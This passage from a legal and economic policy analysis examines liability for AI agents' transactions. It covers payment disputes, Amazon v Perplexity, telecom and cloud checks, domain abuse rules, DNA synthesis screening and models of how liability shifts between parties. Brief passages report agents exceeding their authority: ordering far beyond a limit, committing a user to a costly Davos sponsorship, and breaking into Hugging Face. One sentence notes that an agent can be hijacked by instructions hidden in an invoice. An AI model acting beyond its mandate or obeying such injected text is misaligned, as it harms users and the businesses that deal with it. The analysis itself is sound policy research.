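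A mandate for "paper cups, up to £400" would have shown at once that the café's £30,000 order exceeded the agent's authority. A mandate would be less reliable protection for the business with the fraudster's £800 invoice. The check would block the payment if the mandate allowed the agent to pay only verified accounts, but not if it allowed the agent to "settle invoices below £1,000". Credentials can record a customer's limits, but the customer still has to set sensible ones.

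They could also change what a shop ought to know. A wholesaler that can read the £400 limit and ships £30,000 of cups anyway would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a mistake. A wholesaler that never asks for a mandate has a better excuse, at least until asking becomes normal practice.

### Who bears a disputed charge?

Card networks' rules and consumer law, not a valid signature, determine who pays when a customer disputes a charge. Under ordinary card rules, the merchant usually bears the loss from a fraudulent online charge. If the customer's bank confirmed her identity, for instance by asking her to approve the purchase in its app, the loss generally moves to the bank. A merchant that accepts an agent's order without such a check therefore risks bearing the loss, even if the agent's provider is reputable.

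Those rules were designed for stolen cards, but the typical complaint about an agent will be that it bought the wrong thing. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes a problem for the bank, which may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper allowed it to spend.

An American case suggests that the customer could lose. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his credit card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama court held that the charges were not unauthorised, because the cardholder had voluntarily let someone else use the card. A customer who gives an AI agent her card and a $500 limit is in a similar position, unless the bank or the shop receives the limit in a form it can check. A signed mandate could provide this, which may be its main legal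 value to customers.

Ordinary card disputes involve the customer, her bank, the merchant and the merchant's bank, but not the agent's provider, even though the provider may have caused the error. Any of those four that wants the provider to pay needs a contract with it or a separate legal claim.

### Amazon v Perplexity

Credentials also make agents easier to block, which gives developers a reason not to identify their agents. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that an agent built into a browser clicks the same links and buttons as its user, so it can use a website even if the website's owner objects.

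Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has such an assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) argued that agents must operate openly so that a business can monitor them and restrict harmful conduct. Amazon sued Perplexity in November.

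Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused her order and then overturned it on 4 August.

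The appeals court's reasoning depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The act applies to "whoever" does so, which means a person, and the assistant is a tool. As a company, Perplexity can be a "person" in law, but the user's own browser communicated with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the judges also worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability for browsing with an AI assistant.

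The ruling is narrow. It focuses on entering a computer system, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. If an agent runs on its developer's servers and contacts Amazon directly, that might count as access by the developer. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

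That footnote matters to websites. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. The company won a Ninth Circuit ruling under the same hacking law, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with hiQ owing $500,000 and under a permanent ban.

Amazon has taken that route. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This is only an allegation, but the August ruling depended on how Perplexity's system worked, so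 a different account of the facts could matter a great deal.

The day before, Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, without waiting for a court. It did so after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

### Should a website be able to refuse?

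Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A website also has practical reasons to refuse agents. They can overload it, and their behaviour can interfere with systems that detect fraud by looking for unusual clicks.

But Amazon has a commercial interest too. Perplexity says the lawsuit is meant to suppress a rival that threatens Amazon's income from advertising and from persuading customers to buy more. Shoppers may benefit from an agent that ignores sponsored products, even though it hurts Amazon. The EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the August ruling because large companies often use the hacking law against newcomers that make useful tools.

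McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, also approves of the ruling. In comments on that post, the law professor Eric Goldman is less sure where it leads. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may be the one Amazon can sue. Goldman thinks it would be bad if people had to research whether they were legally allowed to visit each website before visiting it, but he also sees why the law might respect Amazon's very clear refusal, and he expects no easy answer.

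Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether a user who already has the right to place an order by hand may choose software to place it for her. They compare three answers in an economic model and propose a compromise called certified delegation.

If the platform decides which agents to accept, users and developers have little reason to invest in agents for it, because once they have invested, the platform can block those agents or demand a share of the gains. Economists call this hold-up. If the user decides, this problem is smaller, but the developer may spend too little on safety because others bear some of the harm. Under certified delegation, the platform must accept an agent that meets a published standard and may refuse one that doesn't.

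To qualify, an agent would have to show that its user had authorised the task and could withdraw permission. It would also need to keep reliable logs, collect only necessary data and respect limits on how often it contacts the site. Permission to compare products would not include permission to buy them. The platform could still suspend a certified agent for documented misconduct, but it would have to give reasons, and the provider could appeal.

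Zhang and Xu also suggest who should pay when something goes wrong. The agent's provider would be liable for actions outside the user's permission, and the user for fraudulent instructions. The platform would be liable for arbitrarily refusing certified agents and for careless authentication. In the café example, the provider would pay for the extra 990 boxes. It would also pay if the owner had cancelled the agent's permission the week before and the agent had ordered anyway. The wholesaler would be liable if its careless authentication had let an impostor order in the café's name.

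This division is sensible because each party pays for what it can control, but the evidence for it is theoretical. Zhang and Xu chose the numbers in their simulations to illustrate the argument, so the results cannot show how large the benefit would be. Choosing a certifier is also difficult. Amazon knows its own systems best but competes with the agents it would be judging, while a government body might be too slow. Zhang and Xu tend to favour independent auditors under public supervision where the platform competes with the agent.

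Certification also cannot guarantee that an agent is behaving properly at a given moment. An agent that passed its test in March could be misled in June by malicious instructions hidden in an invoice, and its credentials would still be valid. A shop would therefore need to be able to pause a suspicious order quickly, even from an approved agent, without first proving its suspicion. The proposal allows temporary emergency suspensions, but a small shop may not have anyone who can judge whether an odd order is an emergency.

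This would affect banks most. Major American banks are already moving to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, and in October 2026 Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan warned customers about "rogue agents". A bank that must refund unauthorised payments, and cannot see the limits a customer gave her agent, can reduce its losses by refusing all agents, including those that would have paid the right invoice. If the law prohibited such blanket refusals, the bank would want to recover its refunds from the provider whose agent exceeded its instructions. Zhang and Xu would let certifiers require high-risk providers to carry insurance or post a bond, without which the bank would have to pay for the mistakes of agents it could not refuse.

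## What must infrastructure providers check before they carry, host or supply?

Unlike a shop, which can read an order before accepting it, a telephone company does not listen to the calls it carries, and a company that rents out servers does not normally look at what its customers run on them. The general law imposes few duties on such firms. After the Cox ruling, for instance, an American internet provider is not liable for copyright infringement merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. Most duties to check come from regulators, private contracts and conditions on public money.

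Companies that make DNA to order belong in this group too. AI can help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin, but the design does no harm until somebody supplies the physical material.

### Telephone networks vouch for the number

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls, which showed a false caller ID. The calls entered the telephone network through the carrier Lingo Telecom.

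American carriers have to sign calls under a system known as STIR/SHAKEN:

1. The carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature with one of three ratings. An A means that it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number shown. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C means that it knows only where the call entered its network.
2. The carriers in between pass the signature along.
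3. The last carrier checks the signature and can use the rating to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

The signature also identifies the carrier that vouched for the call, which helps investigators trace it. Lingo had given Kramer's calls an A, the top rating. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed fining Lingo $2 million. The FCC said Lingo had applied the rating "without making any effort to verify the accuracy of the information".

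In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and follow a compliance plan under a consent decree with the FCC (2024). Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) explains that Lingo must now confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records, and may give A-level attestation only to calls from numbers it assigned itself. These terms bind only Lingo, and none of the penalty went to voters.

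An FCC commissioner argued that Lingo could have limited the harm if it had not approved the calls without checking them. That is plausible, since a lower rating makes a call easier to block. But the rating concerns the number, not the voice. If Kramer had used his own number, an A rating would have been correct even though the voice was fake.

Other rules apply to every carrier, or to those that bring calls in from abroad:

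- A gateway provider, the first American company to handle a foreign call, must sign calls that arrive unsigned in the internet-based parts of its network, under rules the FCC (2022) adopted.
- Every carrier must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the company handing it calls is not using it for a high volume of illegal traffic.
- If the regulator notifies an originating carrier of illegal calls, the carrier must block similar ones.
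- Every carrier must describe its precautions in a public database and, as Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates* notes, recertify the entry by 1 March each year.

A carrier that ignores a notice risks much more than Lingo paid. Under the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2023), the agency can order every company directly downstream to block all of the carrier's traffic. This is a serious deterrent because a carrier that cannot pass on calls has no business left, but the block would also cut off the carrier's honest customers.

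Carriers' duty to watch the company upstream covers only high volumes of illegal calls, so a fraudster who phones one grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice may never come to a carrier's attention. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter checks on upstream companies and stricter ratings. According to the National Law Review, the proposal would extend the duty to all illegal calls and require carriers to document how they vet their partners. The proposal is not final, and it would not require carriers to listen for cloned voices.

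### Cloud hosts have no general duty to know their customers

Anyone who wants to run an AI agent around the clock can rent a server from a cloud host. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American hosts find out who their foreign customers were. Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer* describes three parts:

- Hosts and their foreign resellers would run written identification programmes, much like those of banks.
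- The department could prohibit or restrict service to certain foreign customers, or to customers in certain countries.
- Hosts would report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, a host would have had to question all its customers to learn which were foreign. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the rule would also have covered services such as proxies, which relay a user's traffic, and networks that store copies of websites close to their visitors.

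The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers has stalled. It drew on two executive orders, from January 2021 and October 2023, according to Crowell's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). President Trump has since withdrawn the second order. In March 2025, AGORA's database of AI laws still listed the rule as proposed (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, was still waiting for the final version in May 2026, according to its *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*. Hosts would have a year to comply after the final rule is published, so it cannot have bound anyone in 2026.

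American hosts have no general duty to identify the people who rent computing power, or to check what an agent does with it. Export controls require narrower checks. VOVE ID notes that by January 2026 the Commerce Department had made customer checks a condition of export licences for advanced AI chips. These controls are meant to keep powerful computing away from particular buyers and countries, so they would not stop an agent from sending fake invoices from an ordinary rented server.

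The 2024 proposal might not have done much about that agent either. The rule would not have covered an American fraudster, and a foreign one might have used a stolen or AI-forged identity, as people who open mule accounts already do. An honest customer would also pass the check, even if an outsider had hijacked their agent. The customer may also be one of the best-known companies in the industry, as OpenAI was when its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

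Identifying customers would still give police a name to start from, which helps when an agent has no identity of its own. To stop harm while it is happening, a host would have to monitor behaviour, such as a new server suddenly sending a million emails. Hosts can do this without reading customers' files, but an agent that sends ten targeted fraudulent invoices a day would look like any other small business.

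### Domain registrars must act on evidence

Fraudsters who imitate a company usually want a web address that resembles the real one, like Olysteel.net in the Studco case. Registrars sell these domain names to the public, and a registry manages all the names under one ending, such as .com. Both have contracts with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system.

Since 5 April 2024 those contracts have required registries and registrars to take steps against "well-evidenced" abuse. ICANN's *New Report* (2024) lists what counts:

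- malware
- botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers
- phishing
- pharming, which secretly redirects people to a false site
- spam that delivers any of these

When someone sends the firm good enough evidence of abuse, it has to act, for instance by suspending the domain name so that the website and its email stop working. The firm does not have to search for abuse itself.

That list leaves out a lot of fraud. A copycat shoe shop that collects card numbers probably counts as phishing, but one that takes payment and sends no shoes is harder to classify. Phishing normally means tricking people into revealing passwords or other sensitive information, so a registrar might also doubt whether it covers Olysteel.net, whose users only asked Studco to pay a different account. The duty applies only to generic endings such as .com and .shop, so a fraudster can choose a country's ending, where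 the rules depend on the local registry.

Suspending a domain name can also harm an innocent owner. If criminals hack a bakery's website and hide a phishing page on it, suspension takes down the bakery's orders and email as well. ICANN distinguishes names that criminals registered from names they compromised, and a registrar can deal with a compromised name by asking its owner to remove the page.

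ICANN reported that it opened 192 investigations in the first six months, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 names. NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* gives two-year totals of nearly 530 investigations and more than 25,000 abusive names dealt with. That is about 47 names per investigation, compared with 14 in the first six months. One explanation is that criminals register names in bulk, so a single investigation can uncover a batch of them.

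ICANN resolved more than 480 of those cases, but *Contractual Compliance Twelve-Month Trends on DNS Abuse Reporting* counts some cases as resolved where the registrar turned out to have no usable evidence. ICANN's annual figures show that it received 455 abuse complaints about registries in 2025 and closed 427 before making a first inquiry. None led to a formal breach notice. Some of those complaints may have been vague or sent to the wrong firm. CircleID notes that the number of complaints or cases does not by itself show whether abuse has fallen or enforcement has become tougher.

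A registrar that persistently breaks its contract with ICANN can lose the right to sell domain names. In April 2026, ICANN sent termination notices to eleven registrars that had failed to correct earlier breaches, according to its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026). Registrars can also face termination for matters such as unpaid fees, so the number of notices doesn't measure action against abuse. The same month, ICANN's staff presented a plan in *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026) to look for breaches that complaints and audits miss. The victim of a fake shop has no part in ICANN's enforcement because she is not a party to the contract.

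### DNA suppliers check the order and the customer

A laboratory that needs a gene usually submits the sequence through a supplier's website and receives the DNA by post. Before shipping, a careful supplier runs the sequence through software that looks for matches with dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff find out who the customer is and what the material is for, and then ship the order, refuse it or report it.

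Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids began screening voluntarily in the late 2000s. By then, a company had sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, though it mostly relied on the suppliers' own statements that they did.

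President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, will now test the screening services itself. To appear on the government's list, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) through a service that NIST has verified
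- verify its customers
- report flagged orders to the authorities
- keep its records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that a verified service has not authorised. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

Buyers face most of the pressure to follow the DNA screening rules, although a supplier that falls short loses them as customers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a research institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

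A supplier that sells only to private customers loses nothing. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, also cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who warns that machines already in laboratories could still be misused because manufacturers do not have to buy them back. In addition, NIST may not get the money its work depends on.

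Software that looks for known threats has trouble with new ones. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which AI-designed sequences exposed gaps in screening software. Major suppliers updated their software in response, but later tests found that some updated tools performed better than others and that detection problems remained.

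### Laws that would cover every supplier

Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private customers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* puts the maximum civil penalties at $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. A 2022 California statute already governs where the state's public universities buy genes.

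The UK relies on voluntary guidance from October 2024, which sets no penalty for suppliers that ignore it. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify who is behind every order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In August 2026 ministers were considering legislation that would require laboratories to verify that their customers were legitimate, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

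The strictest plan is the EU's Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025. It would make screening compulsory for every business selling synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Health ministers held only their first debate on it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

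### Checking the customer or checking the content

| Provider | Check on the customer | Check on the content | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US telephone carrier | May this caller use this number? | None | Other carriers block its calls |
| US cloud host | No general duty | No general duty | None yet, because the 2024 proposal is not final |
| Domain registrar (generic endings) | Contact details | Only after it receives evidence of abuse | Loss of its ICANN contract |
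| DNA supplier to federally funded US buyers | Identity and legitimacy | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides | Loss of those buyers |

DNA suppliers can inspect the sequences customers order because biologists can list many of the dangerous ones and few honest customers need them. Speech is harder to inspect because the same sentence can be a joke, a quotation or a fraud, and a telephone company would have to listen to everyone's calls to find the frauds.

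A content check works even if the buyer lies about who she is, but it can miss a threat that nobody has listed. Knowing that the customer is a real laboratory gives a supplier some protection against a design its software does not recognise, although a real laboratory can employ a dangerous person or have its account stolen. Using both checks also lets most honest customers order harmless genes after a routine identity check, while staff save the harder questions for the few orders that software flags.

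However, the customer check has to be a real one. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material from a dangerous virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it. These were 12 of the 13 suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, and 24 of the 25 outside it. The sample is small, but it suggests that a promise to screen made little difference when nobody tested whether suppliers kept it.

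### When the buyer can choose the least careful supplier

Suppose nine of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders, and each of the nine stops 90% of the dangerous ones. This screening stops 81% of dangerous buyers who choose a supplier at random, but none of those who know which supplier does not screen and order from it. Raising the nine suppliers' rate to 99% would still stop none of these informed buyers. Requiring the tenth supplier to use software that stops half of dangerous orders would stop half of the informed buyers.

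The main argument for a compulsory minimum is that a supplier that skips the checks can sell more cheaply and deliver sooner, while its careful competitors pay for safety that benefits everyone. Zakaria and colleagues found public evidence of screening for only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Far more than a tenth of the world's orders may be screened, though, because the large suppliers generally screen and others may do so without advertising it.

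Even a compulsory minimum is weak if suppliers refuse dangerous orders without reporting them. If ten suppliers each stopped 90% of dangerous orders and made their mistakes independently, a buyer who tried each in turn would succeed about 65% of the time. Reporting the first refusal gives the authorities a chance to step in before the second attempt. The new American policy requires such reports, and these may matter more than a small gain in the software's accuracy.

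Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb the costs of compulsory screening more easily than small ones, and might shape the rules to keep small rivals out. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, reply that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper. They cite a UK analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. Such a ratio depends heavily on the likelihood of an attack, which nobody knows precisely.

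Buyers can also avoid a national law by ordering from suppliers abroad, just as fraudsters can avoid a payment rule by moving money another way. But Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They also estimate that a rule for everyone selling to those customers could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep American business. Chinese suppliers such as BGI already say that they screen to the consortium's standard. A small supplier with no American customers would not have this commercial reason to start screening.

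## Do receiver duties make AI developers and deployers more careful or less?

When a receiver stops most of the harm, the developer has less left to prevent and may take less care. That can be sensible, because duplicating the receiver's protection adds no benefit. But it can also leave people exposed where no receiver is checking. A small model with invented numbers shows when each is true.

### A safeguard and a check

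Suppose people use a developer's AI agent to make 1,000 harmful payments a year through one payment system, and each successful payment costs a victim £100. The developer could spend £30,000 on a safeguard that stops half of the payments before they leave the agent. The receiving bank could spend £15,000 on a check that stops 80% of the payments that reach it.

The bank's check alone gives the lowest total cost. The check costs the bank £15,000, and the 200 payments that get through cost the victims £20,000, for a total of £35,000. If the developer then adds its safeguard, only 100 payments get through. That saves the victims another £10,000 but costs the developer £30,000, so the developer is right not to buy it.

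Suppose there is also a second route of the same size where nobody checks, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the UK refund scheme excludes. The safeguard works on both routes because it acts inside the agent. It still prevents £10,000 of harm on the first route and prevents £50,000 on the second, a total of £60,000 at a cost of £30,000.

| Precautions | Total cost, one route | Total cost, two routes |
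|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| Developer's safeguard only | £80,000 | £130,000 |
| Bank's check only | £35,000 | £135,000 |
| Both | £55,000 | £105,000 |

If the bank checks, the developer will buy the safeguard only if it bears more than half of the losses on the two routes. If the bank did no checking, the safeguard would prevent £100,000 of harm, and the developer would buy it if it bore more than 30% of the losses. A developer that bears 40% would buy the safeguard while the bank does nothing and drop it once the bank starts checking, although people on the second route still need it.

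Letting the bank reclaim its losses from the developer does not solve this. Suppose the bank refunds every victim on the first route and recovers all of the money from the developer. The safeguard would then save the developer £10,000 but cost £30,000. To make it worth the cost, the developer would also have to bear more than 40% of the losses on the second route, where there is no bank to bring a claim. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for AI agents' errors.

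The model also assumes that criminals don't switch to the unchecked route. If they moved 400 of the payments there, the safeguard would prevent £76,000 of harm. A successful check can therefore make the developer's safeguard more valuable to society without giving the developer any more reason to buy it. However, criminals can remove safeguards from open-weight models, so these numbers fit fraud through a hijacked agent better than fraud with the criminal's own tools.

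Deployers can become less careful too, because some of them are the victims who get refunds. Suppose a business owner's AI agent pays £800 to a fraudster once every two years. Checking new bank details by hand would save her £400 a year if she bore the loss, but only £50 if her bank refunded all but £100. This may not matter much yet. People are unlikely to take more risks because of a refund they don't know about, and Frontier Economics cites a survey in which only 24% of consumers knew about the UK refund scheme.

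### Will the developer leave the work to others?

A developer can also do less safety work because it knows the law will force someone else to do it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second that adapts it for a particular use.

Suppose each point of safety brings in £2 of revenue, which the two companies split equally. Adding 10 points costs a company £1, adding 50 costs £25 and adding 90 costs £81, so each point costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 50 points, so the product scores 100. Each company earns £100 and spends £25, for a profit of £75.

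Now a regulator requires the second company to sell a product that scores at least 90. The developer can stop investing, because its partner has to reach 90 anyway. The developer earns £90 and spends nothing. The second company spends £81 and keeps £9, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule has reduced the product's safety from 100 to 90.

Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimum standards for both companies avoid this problem and can leave both better off than no regulation would.

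*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing companies, which pay for any accidents. In this model, a minimum standard for those companies never reduces the developer's investment in safety. Tsoy attributes Laufer and colleagues' less reassuring conclusion to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

The order in which the companies invest and negotiate probably matters too. In the first model, they agree how to split the revenue before either invests, so the developer gets its half whichever company does the work. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, and it can charge more for a safer AI model because its customers have less left to fix. The developer may still invest too little, because its customers negotiate separately even though they would gain from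 paying it more for safety as a group.

Unlike the customers in either model, a receiving bank has no contract with the developer of a stranger's agent and pays the developer no fee, so it cannot reward a safer agent by paying more. Both models are purely theoretical, and Tsoy's assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic harm.

There is some evidence that liability at one end of a supply chain affects investment at the other. Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2026), in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, discuss two studies of medicine by Galasso and Luo. One found that laws reducing doctors' malpractice liability were likely to lead to fewer medical instrument patents. A plausible explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer instruments, and manufacturers respond. The other, on medical implants, found that changes in liability risk could spread along the supply chain and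 significantly reduce innovation downstream.

British banks' new liability for authorised push payment (APP) scams seems to have increased demand for tools that detect fraud. Of 23 payment firms that Frontier Economics surveyed, 12 had used outside suppliers in their work against these scams since 2023. The founder of one fraud-technology company said that pitches to investors mentioned the banks' liability. But banks' demand for these tools does not give the developer of an invoice-paying agent a reason to make the agent harder to hijack.

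### What platform liability does in theory

Economists have studied platforms more closely than AI agents. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, consider a platform that charges businesses to reach its users and can pay to find and block the harmful ones. Making the harmful businesses liable is enough if they can pay for all the harm they cause. Otherwise, making the platform liable gives it a reason to raise its prices or look for harmful businesses.

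Suppose an honest advertiser gains £10 from reaching a user and causes £1 of harm on average, while a harmful one gains £14 and causes £20. Neither pays for the harm. The platform charges £10, the most honest advertisers will pay, because a price high enough to keep out harmful advertisers would keep out honest ones too. If the platform isn't liable for the harm, it earns £10 from each harmful advertiser and has no reason to look for them.

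Under Hua and Spier's formula, the platform would pay 80% of the £20 harm caused by each harmful advertiser, or £16. It would then lose £6 on each one, the amount by which the harm exceeds the advertiser's gain. If it had to pay the full £20, it would spend too much on finding harmful advertisers.

That argument for partial liability counts the harmful advertiser's profit as a benefit to society. This is reasonable if the advertiser sells a real but risky product, but most people would leave out a thief's profit. Everyone else then loses £10 overall, and the platform has the right incentive only if it pays the full £20.

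Hua and Spier also find that the best level of liability is the same or higher when the platform sometimes blocks honest businesses by mistake. This is because the platform in their model charges honest businesses everything the service is worth to them, so it bears the whole loss when it blocks one. A bank that closes an account does not bear the customer's share of the loss, so the result does little to answer the worry that liable firms will refuse too many people.

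Liability is less useful where users choose each transaction, as they do on a shopping site. If shoppers understand the risks, they pay less on a dangerous site, so the site already has a reason to remove bad sellers. Platform liability is then unnecessary and can do harm. It becomes useful if shoppers underestimate the danger, if other people suffer the harm, or if shoppers can't see how hard the site is trying to find bad sellers.

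The businesses in Hua and Spier's main model are harmful or safe from the start, so the model shows which of them get onto the platform, not whether liability makes them more careful. Hua and Spier note that sellers choose how safe to make their products in two other papers, by Yasui and Zennyo, and that platform liability often reduces safety in those models. In Yasui's model, a shopper who expects compensation from the platform cares less about a seller's reputation, so the seller has less reason to protect it. An AI developer might respond the same way if customers trusted their banks to put right any harm its agent caused.

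Jeon and colleagues study a different harm, the sale of copies that infringe an inventor's rights. One platform handles all the sales, and buyers know they are getting a copy and are happy with it. To avoid liability, the platform must search for infringing copies to a set standard and remove any it finds. Inventors gain because they face less competition. But prices rise, so some buyers leave, and if enough leave, the inventors end up worse off too. Jeon and colleagues show that if liability reduces innovation, the platform, the inventors, the copiers and the buyers all lose.

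This objection is weaker against duties that target fraud, because victims gain nothing from being defrauded. It is stronger against a rule that makes shops reject AI agents with imperfect credentials, since many of those agents would be useful to honest customers.

### How the cost can reach a developer

A receiver that has paid for a loss can try to recover the money from the developer. The most direct way is through a right of recourse in the rules that required it to pay. The UK scheme gives banks no special claim against an AI developer. The pending EU Payment Services Regulation would let banks recover some refunds from online platforms, but this would apply to a developer only if it also ran such a platform.

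A receiver could instead bring a contribution claim to make someone else who is liable for the same damage pay a share. England has had a statute for this since 1978, and American states have their own rules. But the claim can succeed only if the developer is itself liable to the victim. If a regulator requires a British bank to refund a scam victim, the bank would still have to show that the developer had broken a duty to her.

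*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the kind of dispute that could test these rules. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao suggests that courts use the agent's log to find where it went beyond what its user had authorised, and divide responsibility accordingly.

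Under a California law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The claimant still needs a legal basis for the claim.

The EU's new product liability directive lets some victims claim compensation without showing that the developer was careless. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive covers defective AI systems that companies put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

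Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses. A user might have a claim if her AI agent deleted her family photographs, but if it sent €10,000 to a fraudster, neither she nor the bank that refunded her would have one. The directive therefore changes little for the payments that receivers are most likely to cover.

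Contracts can shift losses further than the general law does. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that companies buying AI systems already obtain some indemnities, citing a commitment Microsoft made in 2023. That commitment concerned copyright claims, so it would not help with a misdirected payment. IMDA's working group of lawyers warned that parties with more bargaining power can use disclaimers to shift most of the risk to consumers. Singapore and some other countries limit such disclaimers. But the receiver usually has no contract with the developer. A card network could change that by requiring agent providers to accept liability before their agents can use the network.

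Receivers such as shops and banks are also generally free to turn away agents that lack credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes several proposals for agent identifiers and credentials, and observes that each ties an agent to its user or deployer. Such a credential would help a shop find out who should pay for a bad order. To put pressure on the developer, it would also have to name the underlying model, so that receivers could refuse agents built on models with poor records.

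Insurers could pass the cost back through premiums. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several new policies, including up to $50 million of cover for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which ties its cover to an audit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), however, cites a report that Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb won approval to drop AI coverage. Insurance also depends on the other routes, because a developer that is unlikely to have to pay for harm needs little cover, and its premium gives it little reason to take more care.

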